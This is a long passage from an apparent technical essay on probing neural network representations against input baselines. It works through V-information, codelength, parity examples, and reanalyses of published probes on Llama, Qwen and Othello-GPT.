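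Finally, the baseline may contain the label itself. In one set of conversations that Garg re-examined, role-played users wrote messages meant to reveal their age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. A classifier on short runs of text recovered these attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy. The published probes on Llama-2-Chat's activations scored 94% to 98%, always within the text classifier's margin of error. Garg concludes that these scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the attributes. A probe could score this well even if the representation only preserved the telltale words, so even the raw score is not evidence that the model inferred anything about the user.

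### Parity under each measure

Parity shows how much the measures can differ for a single network. Let X be k independent fair bits, with k at least 2, let Y be their parity, and let the representation be that parity bit. The entropy of Y is 1 bit. The input and the representation each determine Y, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with it, and the gain is 0.

To analyze a linear probe, we can write each bit as a sign, +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, so that the parity is the product of all k signs. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah point out in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that the parities of two different sets of bits are uncorrelated when the bits are random. A single bit is the parity of a set of one, and a constant is the parity of the empty set, so the target is uncorrelated with every term in the probe's weighted sum. The probe's average margin is therefore zero,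 and by the same convexity argument as for two-bit XOR, its cross-entropy can't fall below 1 bit. The linear V-information is 0 bits for the input and 1 bit for the representation, so the gain is 1 bit.

A more flexible probe can also multiply bits together. The product of fewer than k signs is the parity of a smaller set, so it is also uncorrelated with the target. For k = 20, a polynomial probe that can use every product of up to 19 bits has 1,048,575 coefficients and does no better than guessing. Adding a coefficient for the product of all 20 bits lets it predict every label.

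| Measure | Input | Representation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| V-information, linear probes | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| V-information, polynomials of degree k − 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| V-information, polynomials of degree k | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear rule that has no V-information can still have an accuracy above 50%. For ten bits, the rule "even if at most four bits are 1, otherwise odd" is correct for 638 of the 1,024 possible inputs, or 62.3%. Its mistakes have large enough margins to cancel out the correct answers, so a probe trained on cross-entropy would learn weights of zero and miss this rule. The same representation therefore gains the full 1 bit in cross-entropy but at most 37.7 percentage points in accuracy over the best linear rule.

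The gain also doesn't track how much of the computation a network has finished. Suppose the representation of ten bits consists of two bits, the parity of the first five and the parity of the last five. Computing the full parity takes nine XOR operations, and the network has done eight of them. A linear probe can't combine the two parities, so its gain and conditional gain are both 0. A quadratic probe can combine them but can't compute the full parity from the ten raw bits, so its gain is 1 bit.

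### A probe that can represent the target but doesn't learn it

V-information assumes that training finds the best probe in the family, but for parity this assumption can fail completely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the parity of a random, secret subset of the input bits. The hidden layer had ten times as many units as there were input bits, more than enough to represent any parity. As the number of bits grew, the networks learned less in the same number of steps, and at around 30 bits they stayed at chance. With such a network as the baseline probe, a representation that holds the parity would show a gain of about 1 bit. All of that gain would come from the failure to train the baseline, because the true difference in V-information is 0.

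Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain the failure through the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. For common losses, the target affects the gradient through its correlation with certain functions of the input. Thirty bits have 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible parities, all uncorrelated with each other. The squared correlations of any one function with all of them therefore have a fixed maximum total, and the average is at most about a billionth of it. As a result, the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the target, and making the network wider or deeper doesn't help.

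This argument relies on the subset being unknown. The parity of all the bits is a known function, and whether a network learns it can depend on its starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) studies this task in networks with one hidden layer. If the hidden weights start at random as +1 or −1, a large enough network learns the parity perfectly in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. The paper proves that if the weights are instead drawn from a normal distribution, a standard form of gradient descent with slightly noisy gradients does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps.

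Weights of ±1 work because a hidden unit's weighted sum then depends only on a count of the bits that differ from their weights. With bits written as signs, the sum is k minus twice that count. Whether the count is odd or even gives the parity of the bits, up to a flip that depends only on the weights. With enough such units, the parity is linearly separable before the hidden layer is trained. Normally distributed weights don't preserve this count. Abbe and colleagues found that the positive result survives small random changes to the ±1 weights, proportional in size to 1/k, but they expect learning to fail when the changes are large.

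Batch size, the number of examples used in each training step, can matter too. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time from carefully chosen starting weights that don't depend on which parity is being learned. So whether a neural probe can read the target from the input depends on its architecture, starting weights, batch size and number of training steps. Changing only the starting weights could reduce a gain of 1 bit to 0.

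### Codelength as pure learning cost

Codelength already includes the extra bits needed because the probe has to be learned. If the target is deterministic and the family contains a probe that computes g, the best probe needs no bits for the labels, so the whole codelength consists of these extra bits. Whitney and colleagues observe more generally that when the true distribution gives one outcome all the probability, every bit of the code is surplus. Voita and Titov note that no code can be shorter on average than the conditional entropy of the labels, but that entropy is zero here, so it doesn't limit how short the code can be.

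If no probe in the family computes g, the codelength grows without bound as labels are added. A logistic learner, which fits a linear-logistic probe to the labels seen so far, has an expected loss of at least 1 bit on each new parity label, however many it has seen. Its codelength for n labels, given the raw input bits, is therefore at least n bits on average, even though the input leaves no uncertainty in the target.

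A learner that considers only parities does far better:

1. It starts with all 2ᵏ subsets of the k bits, each with equal weight.
2. It predicts each label by averaging the answers that the subsets give.
3. After seeing the label, it discards every subset that gave the wrong answer.

Its codelength is the same as for solving equations in the noisy-label example. A label takes 1 bit to encode if half of the remaining subsets predict each value, and no bits if they all predict the same value. Each 1-bit label rules out half of the remaining subsets, so the total for any number of labels is at most k bits, the number needed to name one of the 2ᵏ subsets.

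The table gives expected codelengths in bits for 10,000 labels and k = 10, where the true target is the parity of all ten bits. For a single bit of input, the logistic learner is equivalent to the lookup table from the noun example, so entries for that case use the lookup table's codelength.

| Learner | Ten raw bits | Parity bit alone | Codelength gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | at least 10,000 | 14 | at least 9,986 |
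| Averages over all functions of its input | 1,024 | 2 | 1,022 |
| Averages over all parities | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Considers only the parity of all its input bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the same representation, target and dataset, the codelength gain ranges from zero to almost 10,000 bits. In each row, it measures how much the learner would otherwise have had to learn from the labels, which depends on its initial assumptions. In the three lower rows, the codelengths stop growing, so the gain per label shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate. For deterministic targets, the total gain in bits is more useful to report than the gain per label.

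A representation can also help one learner and not another. Suppose the network keeps all ten raw bits and appends their parity as an eleventh. A linear probe gains 1 bit per label because it can put all its weight on the new bit. The learner that averages over parities treats the appended bit like any other, so it still needs 10 bits and its codelength gain is zero.

Finzi and colleagues define a related pair of quantities for an observer with a time limit. Among the programs that run within the limit, they choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels given the program and the inputs. The program's length is the conditional epiplexity, and the expected number of bits for the labels is the conditional time-bounded entropy. Parity has a short program that counts the ones and checks whether the count is odd, so both quantities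 are small. For the parity of a secret subset, the program must also specify the subset, which takes up to k more bits. If the time limit is too short for any program that reads the necessary bits, the labels look random, and their time-bounded entropy is about 1 bit each even though H(Y|X) is 0.

Finzi and colleagues roughly estimate epiplexity as the area between the loss curve and the final loss. For the learner that averages over parities, the final loss is zero, so this area is the whole codelength. The logistic learner's loss starts at about 1 bit and stays there, so the area is close to zero. A small area can therefore mean that the target was trivial to learn or that the learner never learned it. Reporting the final loss as well distinguishes the two cases.

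### Re-encoding the input

The gain can change while the network and the target stay the same. If a linear baseline probe receives the product of all k signs along with the raw bits, it predicts the parity perfectly, and the gain of the parity representation falls from 1 bit to 0. The product adds no information, since the bits determine it.

A second encoding has the same effect without giving the baseline probe the answer as an extra feature. It replaces each bit with the parity of all the bits up to and including it, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. This running parity is reversible and turns k independent fair bits into k independent fair bits, so no statistical test on the inputs could show which string is the original. The last new bit is the parity of the whole original string, so a linear probe can read it, but the original second bit is now the XOR of the first two new bits, which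 a linear probe can't compute.

Suppose a network's representation contains both the full parity and the second original bit, and k is at least 3. Its linear gains over the two encodings are:

| Target | Gain over raw bits | Gain over running parities |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | +1 | 0 |
| Second original bit | 0 | +1 |

Ordinary data has the same property. Whether a whole number is even depends only on its last digit in decimal, but on the sum of all its digits in base 3. For long random numbers, a linear probe on the decimal digits would predict evenness perfectly, while one on the base-3 digits would barely beat chance. Converting from base 3 to decimal is the same kind of re-encoding as decryption, which Xu and colleagues use to show that processing can create V-information.

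Reversible linear changes, such as rotating or stretching the input, are harmless because they leave the linear V-information unchanged.

The obvious encoding for measuring how a network has changed the readability of its input is the format in which the network receives that input. With any other format, the gain would include the effects of preprocessing done outside the network. The gain still depends partly on the format, though. Two language models with different tokenizers could develop equally readable representations of a word's spelling and still have different gains, because spelling was easier to read from one model's tokens.

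### Inputs and representations in different formats

Often the baseline probe can't take the network's input in its original format. A sentence is a variable-length sequence of tokens, whereas a linear probe takes a fixed-length list of numbers. The researcher has to convert the sentence into such a list, and the conversion may lose information or require a different kind of probe.

A common solution is to average the word vectors in each sentence. Hewitt and colleagues did this for sentiment, at both the embedding layer and the later layers. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average at the embedding layer. Their averages can differ at a later layer, because each word's vector there depends on its context. The baseline therefore has only part of the input's information, even though it includes every word. For a target that depends on word order, some of the gain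 comes from information that averaging removed from the baseline but not from the later layer.

How much this matters depends on the target. Averaging a string of ten bits leaves only the share of ones. An observer with unlimited computation can still work out the string's parity from that share, but generally not its first bit, which a linear probe could have read before the averaging.

Placing the tokens side by side keeps their order but makes the baseline probe harder to train. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a linear probe that gives every token its own coordinate at every position has a million weights per label, while a probe on a typical hidden vector has a few thousand. The baseline probe also has to learn about each word separately at each position. With a few thousand labelled sentences, it could easily have too little data to learn the task well, and that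 alone could explain a large gain.

A third option is to give text and activations different predictors. If the baseline probe comes from a family V and the other probe from a family U, the gain in bits estimates

H_V(Y|B) − H_U(Y|φ(X))

This is no longer a difference in information for a single observer, so a change in either family can change its sign.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states reveal that a reasoning model's answer is wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compares a small transformer probe on the hidden states of Qwen3 models with decision trees on eleven features of the reasoning text. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77, respectively, for the trees. Logistic regression on the same text features did worse than the trees, so the probe's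 gain over a linear baseline would have been larger.

Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance to require a gain of 0.05 before concluding that a probe used information in the hidden states, and neither model reached it. A fixed margin helps avoid overinterpreting small differences between predictors, but it can't rule out that a better text-based predictor would eliminate a larger gain.

### Deterministic in principle, noisy in practice

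Labels can contain errors even when the underlying rule is exact. Suppose an annotator flips each parity label with probability α. The full input then leaves some uncertainty:

H(Y|X) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α)

For α = 0.01 this is 0.081 bits. The largest possible linear gain falls from 1 bit to 0.919 bits, and the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 99%.

The effect on codelength is greater, because noise adds bits for every label. With 10,000 labels and a 1% error rate, noise adds about 808 bits. A learner that knows the error rate and averages over all parities of ten bits needs at most 10 more bits on average to learn the parity. These learning bits, which were the entire codelength without noise, are now at most about 1% of it. Subtracting one representation's codelength from another's removes the noise term if both representations determine the true parity. Surplus description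 length removes it from a single codelength if the researcher sets the required loss at the noise level.

Noise also makes the parity of a secret subset much harder to learn, because a single wrong label can spoil the equations that would otherwise reveal the subset. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), researchers believe that with even a very small amount of noise, the number of steps any algorithm needs grows like the number of input bits raised to a power proportional to the size of the subset. The averaging learner avoids this problem only by tracking all 2ᵏ subsets, which is feasible for 10 bits but not for 100. A gain over the full input that any good algorithm could eliminate with clean labels may therefore persist when the labels are slightly noisy, even though the available information has barely changed.

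Sometimes the noise comes from estimating the label. Subhnil and colleagues also tried to locate the step at which a failed line of reasoning becomes unrecoverable. They define this as the first step from which the model's chance of reaching a correct answer never rises above 10%. For a given model and a completed text, those chances are fixed numbers, so the target is deterministic. But the researchers had to estimate each chance by letting the model continue from that point between 4 and 16 times. If the true chance is 20%, eight attempts all fail about 17% of the time, and four all fail about 41% of the time.

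A probe trained to find the step in the smaller model's reasoning did no better than a rule based only on text length in all ten runs. Subhnil and colleagues say that the highest achievable score on these labels is unknown, and they suspect that label noise explains most of the result. I find this plausible because averaging several of their probes beat the length rule in one of two versions. Without an estimate of that score, a gain near zero could equally mean that the hidden states or the labels lack the information.

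Labelling some items twice gives a rough ceiling on accuracy. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, two sets of yes-or-no labels that agree on 98% of items imply an error rate of about 1% in each set.

The same study shows that a target can be deterministic under one definition of the input but not another. The completed text determines where the reasoning became unrecoverable. If a probe reads only the text so far, its input may not determine this point, which also depends on steps the model has yet to generate. Subhnil and colleagues prove that no function of the earlier text can recover the exact value when those steps could still change it.

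### Choosing a measure

A researcher can usually tell which of the four cases applies from the baseline scores alone, before looking at any activations. The table lists what can still be measured in each case.

| Situation | What the gain can show | More informative measure | What the result is relative to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe can read the target from the full input | Only that the representation made it harder to read | Codelength gain in total bits | The learner and the input encoding |
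| The probe can't read the target from the full input | That the representation made it readable | V-information of each, for several probe families | The family, the encoding and the training method |
| The baseline is part of the input | Missing information and computation combined | Conditional gain over the full input | The family and the encoding |
| The baseline contains the label | Nothing about computation | The same probe on new inputs that don't state the label | How the new inputs differ from the old |

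The first two rows are easy to confuse, because a baseline probe at chance may belong to a family that can't represent the target or may have failed to learn it. Testing shorter inputs can help distinguish the two cases. A linear probe fails on parity whether the input has two bits or thirty. A neural probe that fails at thirty bits will often succeed at five, which suggests that the larger gain at thirty bits comes from the difficulty of training the baseline.

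## What do input baselines change in published probing results?

Kazei notes that studies that probe language models for correct answers rarely compare the probe with a classifier trained on the question text. Garg added similar comparisons to four well-known probing results. Garg's method also accounts for how well the full input could predict the target.

### A score between a floor and a ceiling

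Let O be a declared simple description of the input, I the full input and H the representation. In these terms, the floor is

ρ²_O = 1 − E[Var(Y|O)] / Var(Y)

Var(Y|O) is the variance that remains in the target once O is known. The ceiling, ρ²_I, has the same formula with I in place of O. If a probe on the representation scores R²_H, the share of the headroom, ρ²_I − ρ²_O, that it recovers is

U = (R²_H − ρ²_O) / (ρ²_I − ρ²_O)

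The share is 0 for a probe that only matches the simple description and 1 for a probe that extracts everything available in the input. It is negative if the probe scores below the simple description.

The share can rank results differently from the gain. In the two scGPT datasets described earlier, the gains over sequencing depth were 0.21 and 0.44. With a ceiling of 0.97 in both, the shares were 57% and 52%, so the dataset with the smaller gain had the larger share.

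Garg's proof that headroom can vanish in two ways assumes that the target depends on O and on a hidden variable Z, which the network has to infer from the rest of the input. The headroom times Var(Y) equals the average variance, for a given O, of the change in the best prediction when the rest of the input becomes available. This leads to two upper bounds:

headroom ≤ E[L(O)² · Var(Z|O)] / Var(Y)

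headroom ≤ M² · I(rest of input; Z | O) / (2 · Var(Y))

In the first bound, L(O) is the fastest rate at which the target changes with Z. If the target hardly depends on Z, knowing Z can't help much, and the floor rises towards the ceiling. In the second bound, M is the widest range over which Z can move the target, and the mutual information is in natural-log units. If the rest of the input contains little information about Z, the ceiling falls towards the floor. Garg varied these two factors separately in simulated gene data. The headroom stayed large only when the target depended strongly on Z and the data were also highly informative about Z.

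### When the data change

Garg trained small transformers, the largest with about 794,000 parameters, to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Each input lists 32 studies, with the effect that each one reports and its sampling variance, σᵢ². The true effects also differ from study to study, with a variance τ² that the transformer never receives. If τ² were known, the best estimate would give each study the weight

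wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

The probe predicts the logarithm of the sum of these weights. O is the list of sampling variances. The full input also includes the reported effects, whose spread gives evidence about τ². Because Garg wrote the simulation, numerical integration gives the exact floor and ceiling.

Garg then tested the transformers on data where sampling variance typically made up 71% of a study's total variance, compared with 31% in the training data. The table shows the results for the largest transformer.

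| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Probe on the transformer | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score falls by more than a third, to 0.40, mainly because the reported effects contain much less information about τ² in the shifted data, which lowers the ceiling. The transformer still recovers about the same share of that information, so the drop doesn't mean the representation has stopped working. The remaining 0.40 does require inference about τ², because the floor is only 0.09 even though large sampling variances largely determine the weights by themselves.

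The conditional gain would have been misleading here. With linear probes throughout, it fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom for linear probes also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the conditional gain was about 95% of the headroom both times.

These linear results also show that the share of headroom recovered depends on how the researcher sets the ceiling, as well as on the representation. On the original data, the transformer recovers 78% of the exact headroom but 95% of the headroom that a linear decoder finds in summaries of the full input. The share is stable across the shift with either ceiling.

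The mean squared error of the transformer's own predictions was 12 times as high on the shifted data as on the original data. Garg compares this error with that of a formula that is given τ². The transformer's error was 3% above the formula's on the original data and about twice the formula's on the shifted data. The formula's own error therefore rose about sixfold, so harder data account for much of the transformer's increase but not all of it. The stable share shows that information about the weights survived in the activations, but the transformer may have used it poorly. Alternatively, the rest of the increase may come from not having τ², which matters more when τ² is hard to estimate. Garg did not compute the best possible error without τ², which would help separate these explanations.

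### Places, true statements and users

For the published language-model results, Garg's simple description is a count of the text's short character sequences, sometimes with its short word sequences as well. Garg trained linear models, boosted decision trees and a small neural network on these counts, using the same training examples as the probe, and chose among them on validation data. The chosen model's held-out score is the floor. The table shows selected results, scored by R² for places and dates and by accuracy for the rest. The share assumes a ceiling of 1.

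| Target | Model | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, world | Llama-2-70B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates, United States | Llama-2-70B | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Coordinates, New York City | Llama-2-70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Dates of historical figures | Llama-2-70B | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Dates of songs, films and books | Llama-2-70B | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
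| Truth, from numbers to translations | Llama-2-70B | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | Llama-2-Chat-13B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | Llama-2-Chat-13B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

The place results come from Gurnee and Tegmark, who trained linear probes to predict where a named place is. For places around the world, a baseline that uses only spelling scores 0.61, presumably because names in the same language share letter patterns, but the probe still scores far higher.

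In New York City, many names contain a borough or a number that gives a clue to the location. The floor is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The 70-billion-parameter model's score is within this interval, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score of 0.22 is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form a map of the city, but larger models might just make better use of words in the names. In the original study, the probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of their training data, which is also evidence against a detailed map.

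How researchers split the data can also affect the floor. The floor for songs, films and books may be low because the split puts all of a creator's works in either the training set or the test set, so the baseline can't learn spelling patterns from some of a creator's titles and use them on the others.

Marks and Tegmark reported a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. A text classifier can label their number comparisons almost perfectly, so transfer to another dataset is better evidence for this direction than a probe's accuracy on the comparisons. When both are trained on number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish words, the text classifier performs at chance, while the probe is right 97% of the time.

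This result should hold even with a stronger text classifier, because the wording of number comparisons gives almost no clues about Spanish vocabulary. Only a classifier with outside knowledge could do much better. But the comparison doesn't show what true statements of both kinds share in the activations, which could be truth or something that usually accompanies it, such as how expected a statement is.

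In another transfer test, a text classifier trained on "larger than" statements was wrong on every "smaller than" statement, because the patterns it had learned now went with the opposite label. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time. That is too far below chance to be guessing, so the probe had probably learned which number was larger instead of whether the statement was true. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time.

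For user attributes, where text classifiers matched the published probes, Garg also examined which clues the classifiers used. The user's messages alone gave nearly the same floor as the whole conversation. A classifier trained on the conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on the rest, which Llama-2-Chat wrote, was right only 76% to 90% of the time, so some of what it had learned was the writing style of the model playing the user. A probe tested the same way would have more room to exceed the floor.

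Dividing a probe's gain by the headroom isn't useful when the headroom is this small. For education, the floor is 97%, which leaves about three percentage points of headroom. The main probe scores 96%, about one point below the floor, which gives a share of −0.24. Another probe, which Chen and colleagues trained for steering the model, scores 93%, about four points below the floor, which gives a share of −1.17.

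### Setting the ceiling to 1

Garg can't estimate the ceiling for places or true statements, because a probe's training examples don't teach a decoder where an unfamiliar town is. The table therefore uses the highest possible ceiling. If the real ceiling is lower, the shares in the table are too close to zero. With a ceiling of 0.95, for example, the share for world places would be 88% instead of 77%.

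An underestimated floor makes the shares too high. Garg notes that a stronger text predictor could raise every floor, and that the two errors work in opposite directions. For world places, the floor would have to rise from 0.61 to 0.82 before the share fell to one half. A predictor with some geographic information could raise it that far, though better use of spelling might not.

The definition of ρ²_O also has a problem, because it would put the floor close to 1 here and the headroom close to zero. The character counts nearly always identify the name, and the name nearly always identifies the place, so an unlimited observer could predict the coordinates almost perfectly from O. Garg acknowledges that O in principle holds the same information as the input here. The reported floor is instead the best score that a decoder can learn to reach from O with the probe's training data.

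The headroom measures what the model adds "through knowledge from its training or through computation", in Garg's words. For places, most of what it adds is probably knowledge. A network that had only memorised a table of towns and their coordinates could have an equally large share. The result supports the claim that Llama-2's activations make geographical knowledge easy to read, but it can't show how much computation was involved.

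### The Othello board

The moves in an Othello game determine the board, so predicting the board requires no outside knowledge and the best possible score is exactly 1. A player captures opposing discs by trapping them in a line between two of the player's own, and the captured discs change colour. Garg tested Othello-GPT, a network Li and colleagues had trained on lists of moves, on 1,000 random games. The target was the state of each square, labelled either as black, white or empty, or as mine, theirs or empty, where "mine" means the discs of the player about to move.

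Garg used three baselines, none of which computes captures. The first contains only the move number and the square's position. The second adds whether a player played on the square in the last four moves, and how far the square is from the latest move. The third adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago.

| Baseline | Floor, black/white | Share, linear probe, black/white | Share, nonlinear probe, black/white | Share, linear probe, mine/theirs |
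|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Recent moves added | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Disc placement added | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

Only the baseline changes from row to row. In every row, the linear black/white probe has an accuracy of 74%, the nonlinear black/white probe 89%, and the linear mine/theirs probe 99%. The floors for mine/theirs are almost the same as those for black/white, and the mine/theirs floor in the last row is 0.81.

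The linear black/white probe is right 74% of the time, well above the 46% from always guessing the most common label. But the placement baseline can identify the empty squares, and it is right on 64% of the occupied ones. These figures imply that about 55% of the squares are occupied, so a predictor that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time, almost as often as the probe.

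The share of −0.30 exaggerates the shortfall because Garg's floor of 0.80 comes from boosted decision trees, while the probe is linear. A linear decoder on the same placement features reaches 0.76, which changes the share to −0.07. This decoder is limited in the same way as the linear probe, since its features record whether the player about to move placed the disc, not the disc's colour.

Garg concludes that disc placement explains the linear black/white score. That score gives no evidence of anything beyond disc placement, but the 99% accuracy in the other encoding does.

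The mine/theirs result is the stronger one. Part of the headroom above the placement baseline comes from information the baseline lacks, although Garg attributes all of it to captures. The baseline describes only the square whose state it predicts, but captures also depend on the surrounding discs. The same record for all 64 squares would contain the whole game, since it includes when each move took place. Garg points out that a baseline that approximated captures would also score higher. Even if a better baseline reached 95%, the probe would still recover about 72% of the remaining headroom.

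### Nash equilibria and a linear baseline

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used an input baseline in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* to test whether an inference came from the language model or from the probe. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the rules of a game in which two players each choose action A or B, and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt.

The first target was the opponent's strategy, meaning how often the opponent plays each action. The second was which of two described types the opponent belongs to. The third was the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the games for this target, one player's gain was always the other's loss, and the prompt contained no earlier rounds.

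The baseline was a linear predictor given the prompt's information as numbers: the payoffs, past actions, round number and, where relevant, the descriptions of the two types. It predicted the opponent's strategy, which is roughly the frequency of each past action, almost as well as the probe did. For the other two targets, the baseline stayed near chance, while the probe was well above chance. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that "the LLM itself performs the transformation" from the observations to the hidden quantities.

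The baseline's failure on the equilibrium follows from the formula. Let a and b be a player's payoffs for action A when the opponent plays A and B, and let c and d be the payoffs for action B. If the equilibrium requires both players to randomise, the player chooses A with probability

p = (d − c) / (a − b − c + d)

In one prompt, the payoffs 3.7, 9.1, 8.5 and 4.2 give p = 0.44. Raising d increases p if a is greater than b and reduces it if a is smaller.

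No linear baseline could have beaten a constant guess on average, whatever the language model was doing. Replacing every payoff x with 10 − x leaves p unchanged, and the new game is exactly as likely as the old one because Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs uniformly between 0 and 10. Any weighted sum of the payoffs averages to the same constant over every such pair of games. Because the losses used to train linear predictors are convex, always predicting that constant does at least as well on average as the weighted sum.

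The opponent's type has a similar structure. Frequent use of A is evidence for the first type only if that type plays A more often than the second does. A small neural network given the same numbers could learn rules like these, and a baseline that received p as an extra feature would have the answer. Either would raise the baseline score and shrink the probe's gain without any change to Llama.

Part of the conclusion follows, because if a linear probe can predict p from the activations but not from the numbers in the prompt, nonlinear steps in the model must have contributed to that prediction. But the model need not have computed the equilibrium. For example, it might compare payoffs to choose an action, and some activations might combine those comparisons with the payoffs. A linear probe could then approximate p from those activations, much as it can compute the XOR of two bits from the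 bits and their AND.

Sobotka and colleagues also tried a nonlinear probe and measured online codelengths, but applied both only to the model's activations. For the opponent's type, the online code was almost as long as a uniform code in the early layers, but at layer 40 of Llama the uniform code was 1.85 times as long as the online code. This increase could come from computation, the movement of information, or both. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, whose initial vector contains nothing about the particular game, so the model first has to bring the relevant information to that position. Applying the nonlinear probe and the online code to the observed numbers too would better test whether the model has made the target easier to learn.

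A baseline can also include a lot of computation that people have already done. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, gave five language models descriptions of optimisation problems and used their activations to predict which algorithm would work best. The activations were about as useful as features that experts had designed for each type of problem. The gain over those features is therefore close to zero, but they are a much harder baseline to match than the raw numbers in a prompt. Matching them is useful to someone choosing an algorithm, but it does not establish that the models calculate the same features as the experts.

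### Correct answers and refusals

Kazei's study of Qwen3-1.7B shows how much probing results can depend on giving different targets comparable baselines. The model answered 784 factual questions, and a separate call to the same model graded each answer as correct, wrong or a refusal. Kazei compared probes on the activations with four baselines. The first uses word counts, and the second uses features such as the question's length and any year it mentions. The third adds the subject area, and the fourth also adds whether the question is about a well-known fact, an obscure fact or an event after the training cutoff.

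When the task is to predict whether a question concerns events after the cutoff, the question's category is identical to the label, so a baseline that uses the category scores 100%. Kazei excludes this baseline. Including it would have changed the reported gain of 3.0 points to a loss of 1.8.

For predicting correctness, the category is a person's judgement of how likely the model is to know the answer, and it is not the label itself. The table shows accuracies in percent and gains in percentage points.

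| Target | Word counts | Strongest baseline | Probe | Gain over strongest | Gain over word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 76.7 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 | +5.7 |
| Correct, before the cutoff | 79.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 | +5.1 |
| Correct, obscure facts only | 75.2 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 | +5.3 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 82.0 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 77.4 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 | +9.6 |

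Kazei concludes that the activations add little information about correctness but clearly add some about refusals. The difference between the two gains is large when measured against the strongest baselines. It is smaller against word counts, which are the same kind of baseline for every target. There, the gains across all questions are 5.7 points for correctness and 7.4 for refusals. Much of the contrast therefore comes from baseline features that help predict correctness but not refusals, including the human difficulty category.

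The gains also depend on the grader. Kazei repeated the comparison with labels from a stricter grader, a Gemini model that could search the web. The gain over word counts fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 for correctness, which reversed their order. (The original gains differ slightly from those in the table because Kazei refitted the baseline.) Both gains remain positive, but the evidence that the gain is larger for refusals is weak.

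Small gains may also partly reflect selection, because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best of at most four predictors. Kazei therefore expects a slightly positive gain even when the activations add nothing, and warns that this bias affects margins within a couple of points of zero. The 2.4-point gain for correctness is only just outside that range.

A gain for refusals is also less surprising than one for correctness. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". The best probe reads the final layer, where one linear step produces the scores for the first word of the answer, so, as Kazei observes, some encoding of the refusal must exist there. The model always chose the most probable next word, so the question fully determines whether it refuses, by a rule that is largely the network itself. A text classifier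 would have to imitate the network to eliminate the gain.

The gain for correctness also isn't small for every model. Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on balanced samples from two public trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. The gains over the strongest baseline were 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen, but 24.9 and 21.3 points for Llama. Llama refused many more questions, which could have made its correct answers easier to detect, but its gains were still 20.8 and 17.7 points without the refusals. Kazei thinks a better text classifier could probably beat the baselines, so these gains may be too high, but it would have to be about 20 points more accurate to eliminate Llama's gains.

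## How much of a gain would an untrained network show?

A network with random weights also transforms its input, so a probe can gain over an input baseline even before the network is trained. To measure this gain, researchers train the same probe on φ₀(X), the activations of an untrained copy of the network.

### Random units on two bits

A linear probe can't predict a XOR b from the two bits, because its scores always satisfy s(0,1) + s(1,0) = s(0,0) + s(1,1). Now pass the bits through three ReLU units with arbitrary weights:

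h₁ = ReLU(0.8a + 0.5b − 0.6)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.7a + 0.9b + 0.2)

h₃ = ReLU(0.6a − 0.4b + 0.1)

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | −40h₁ + 50h₂ + 90h₃ | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 19 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 55 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 55 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 19 | 0 |

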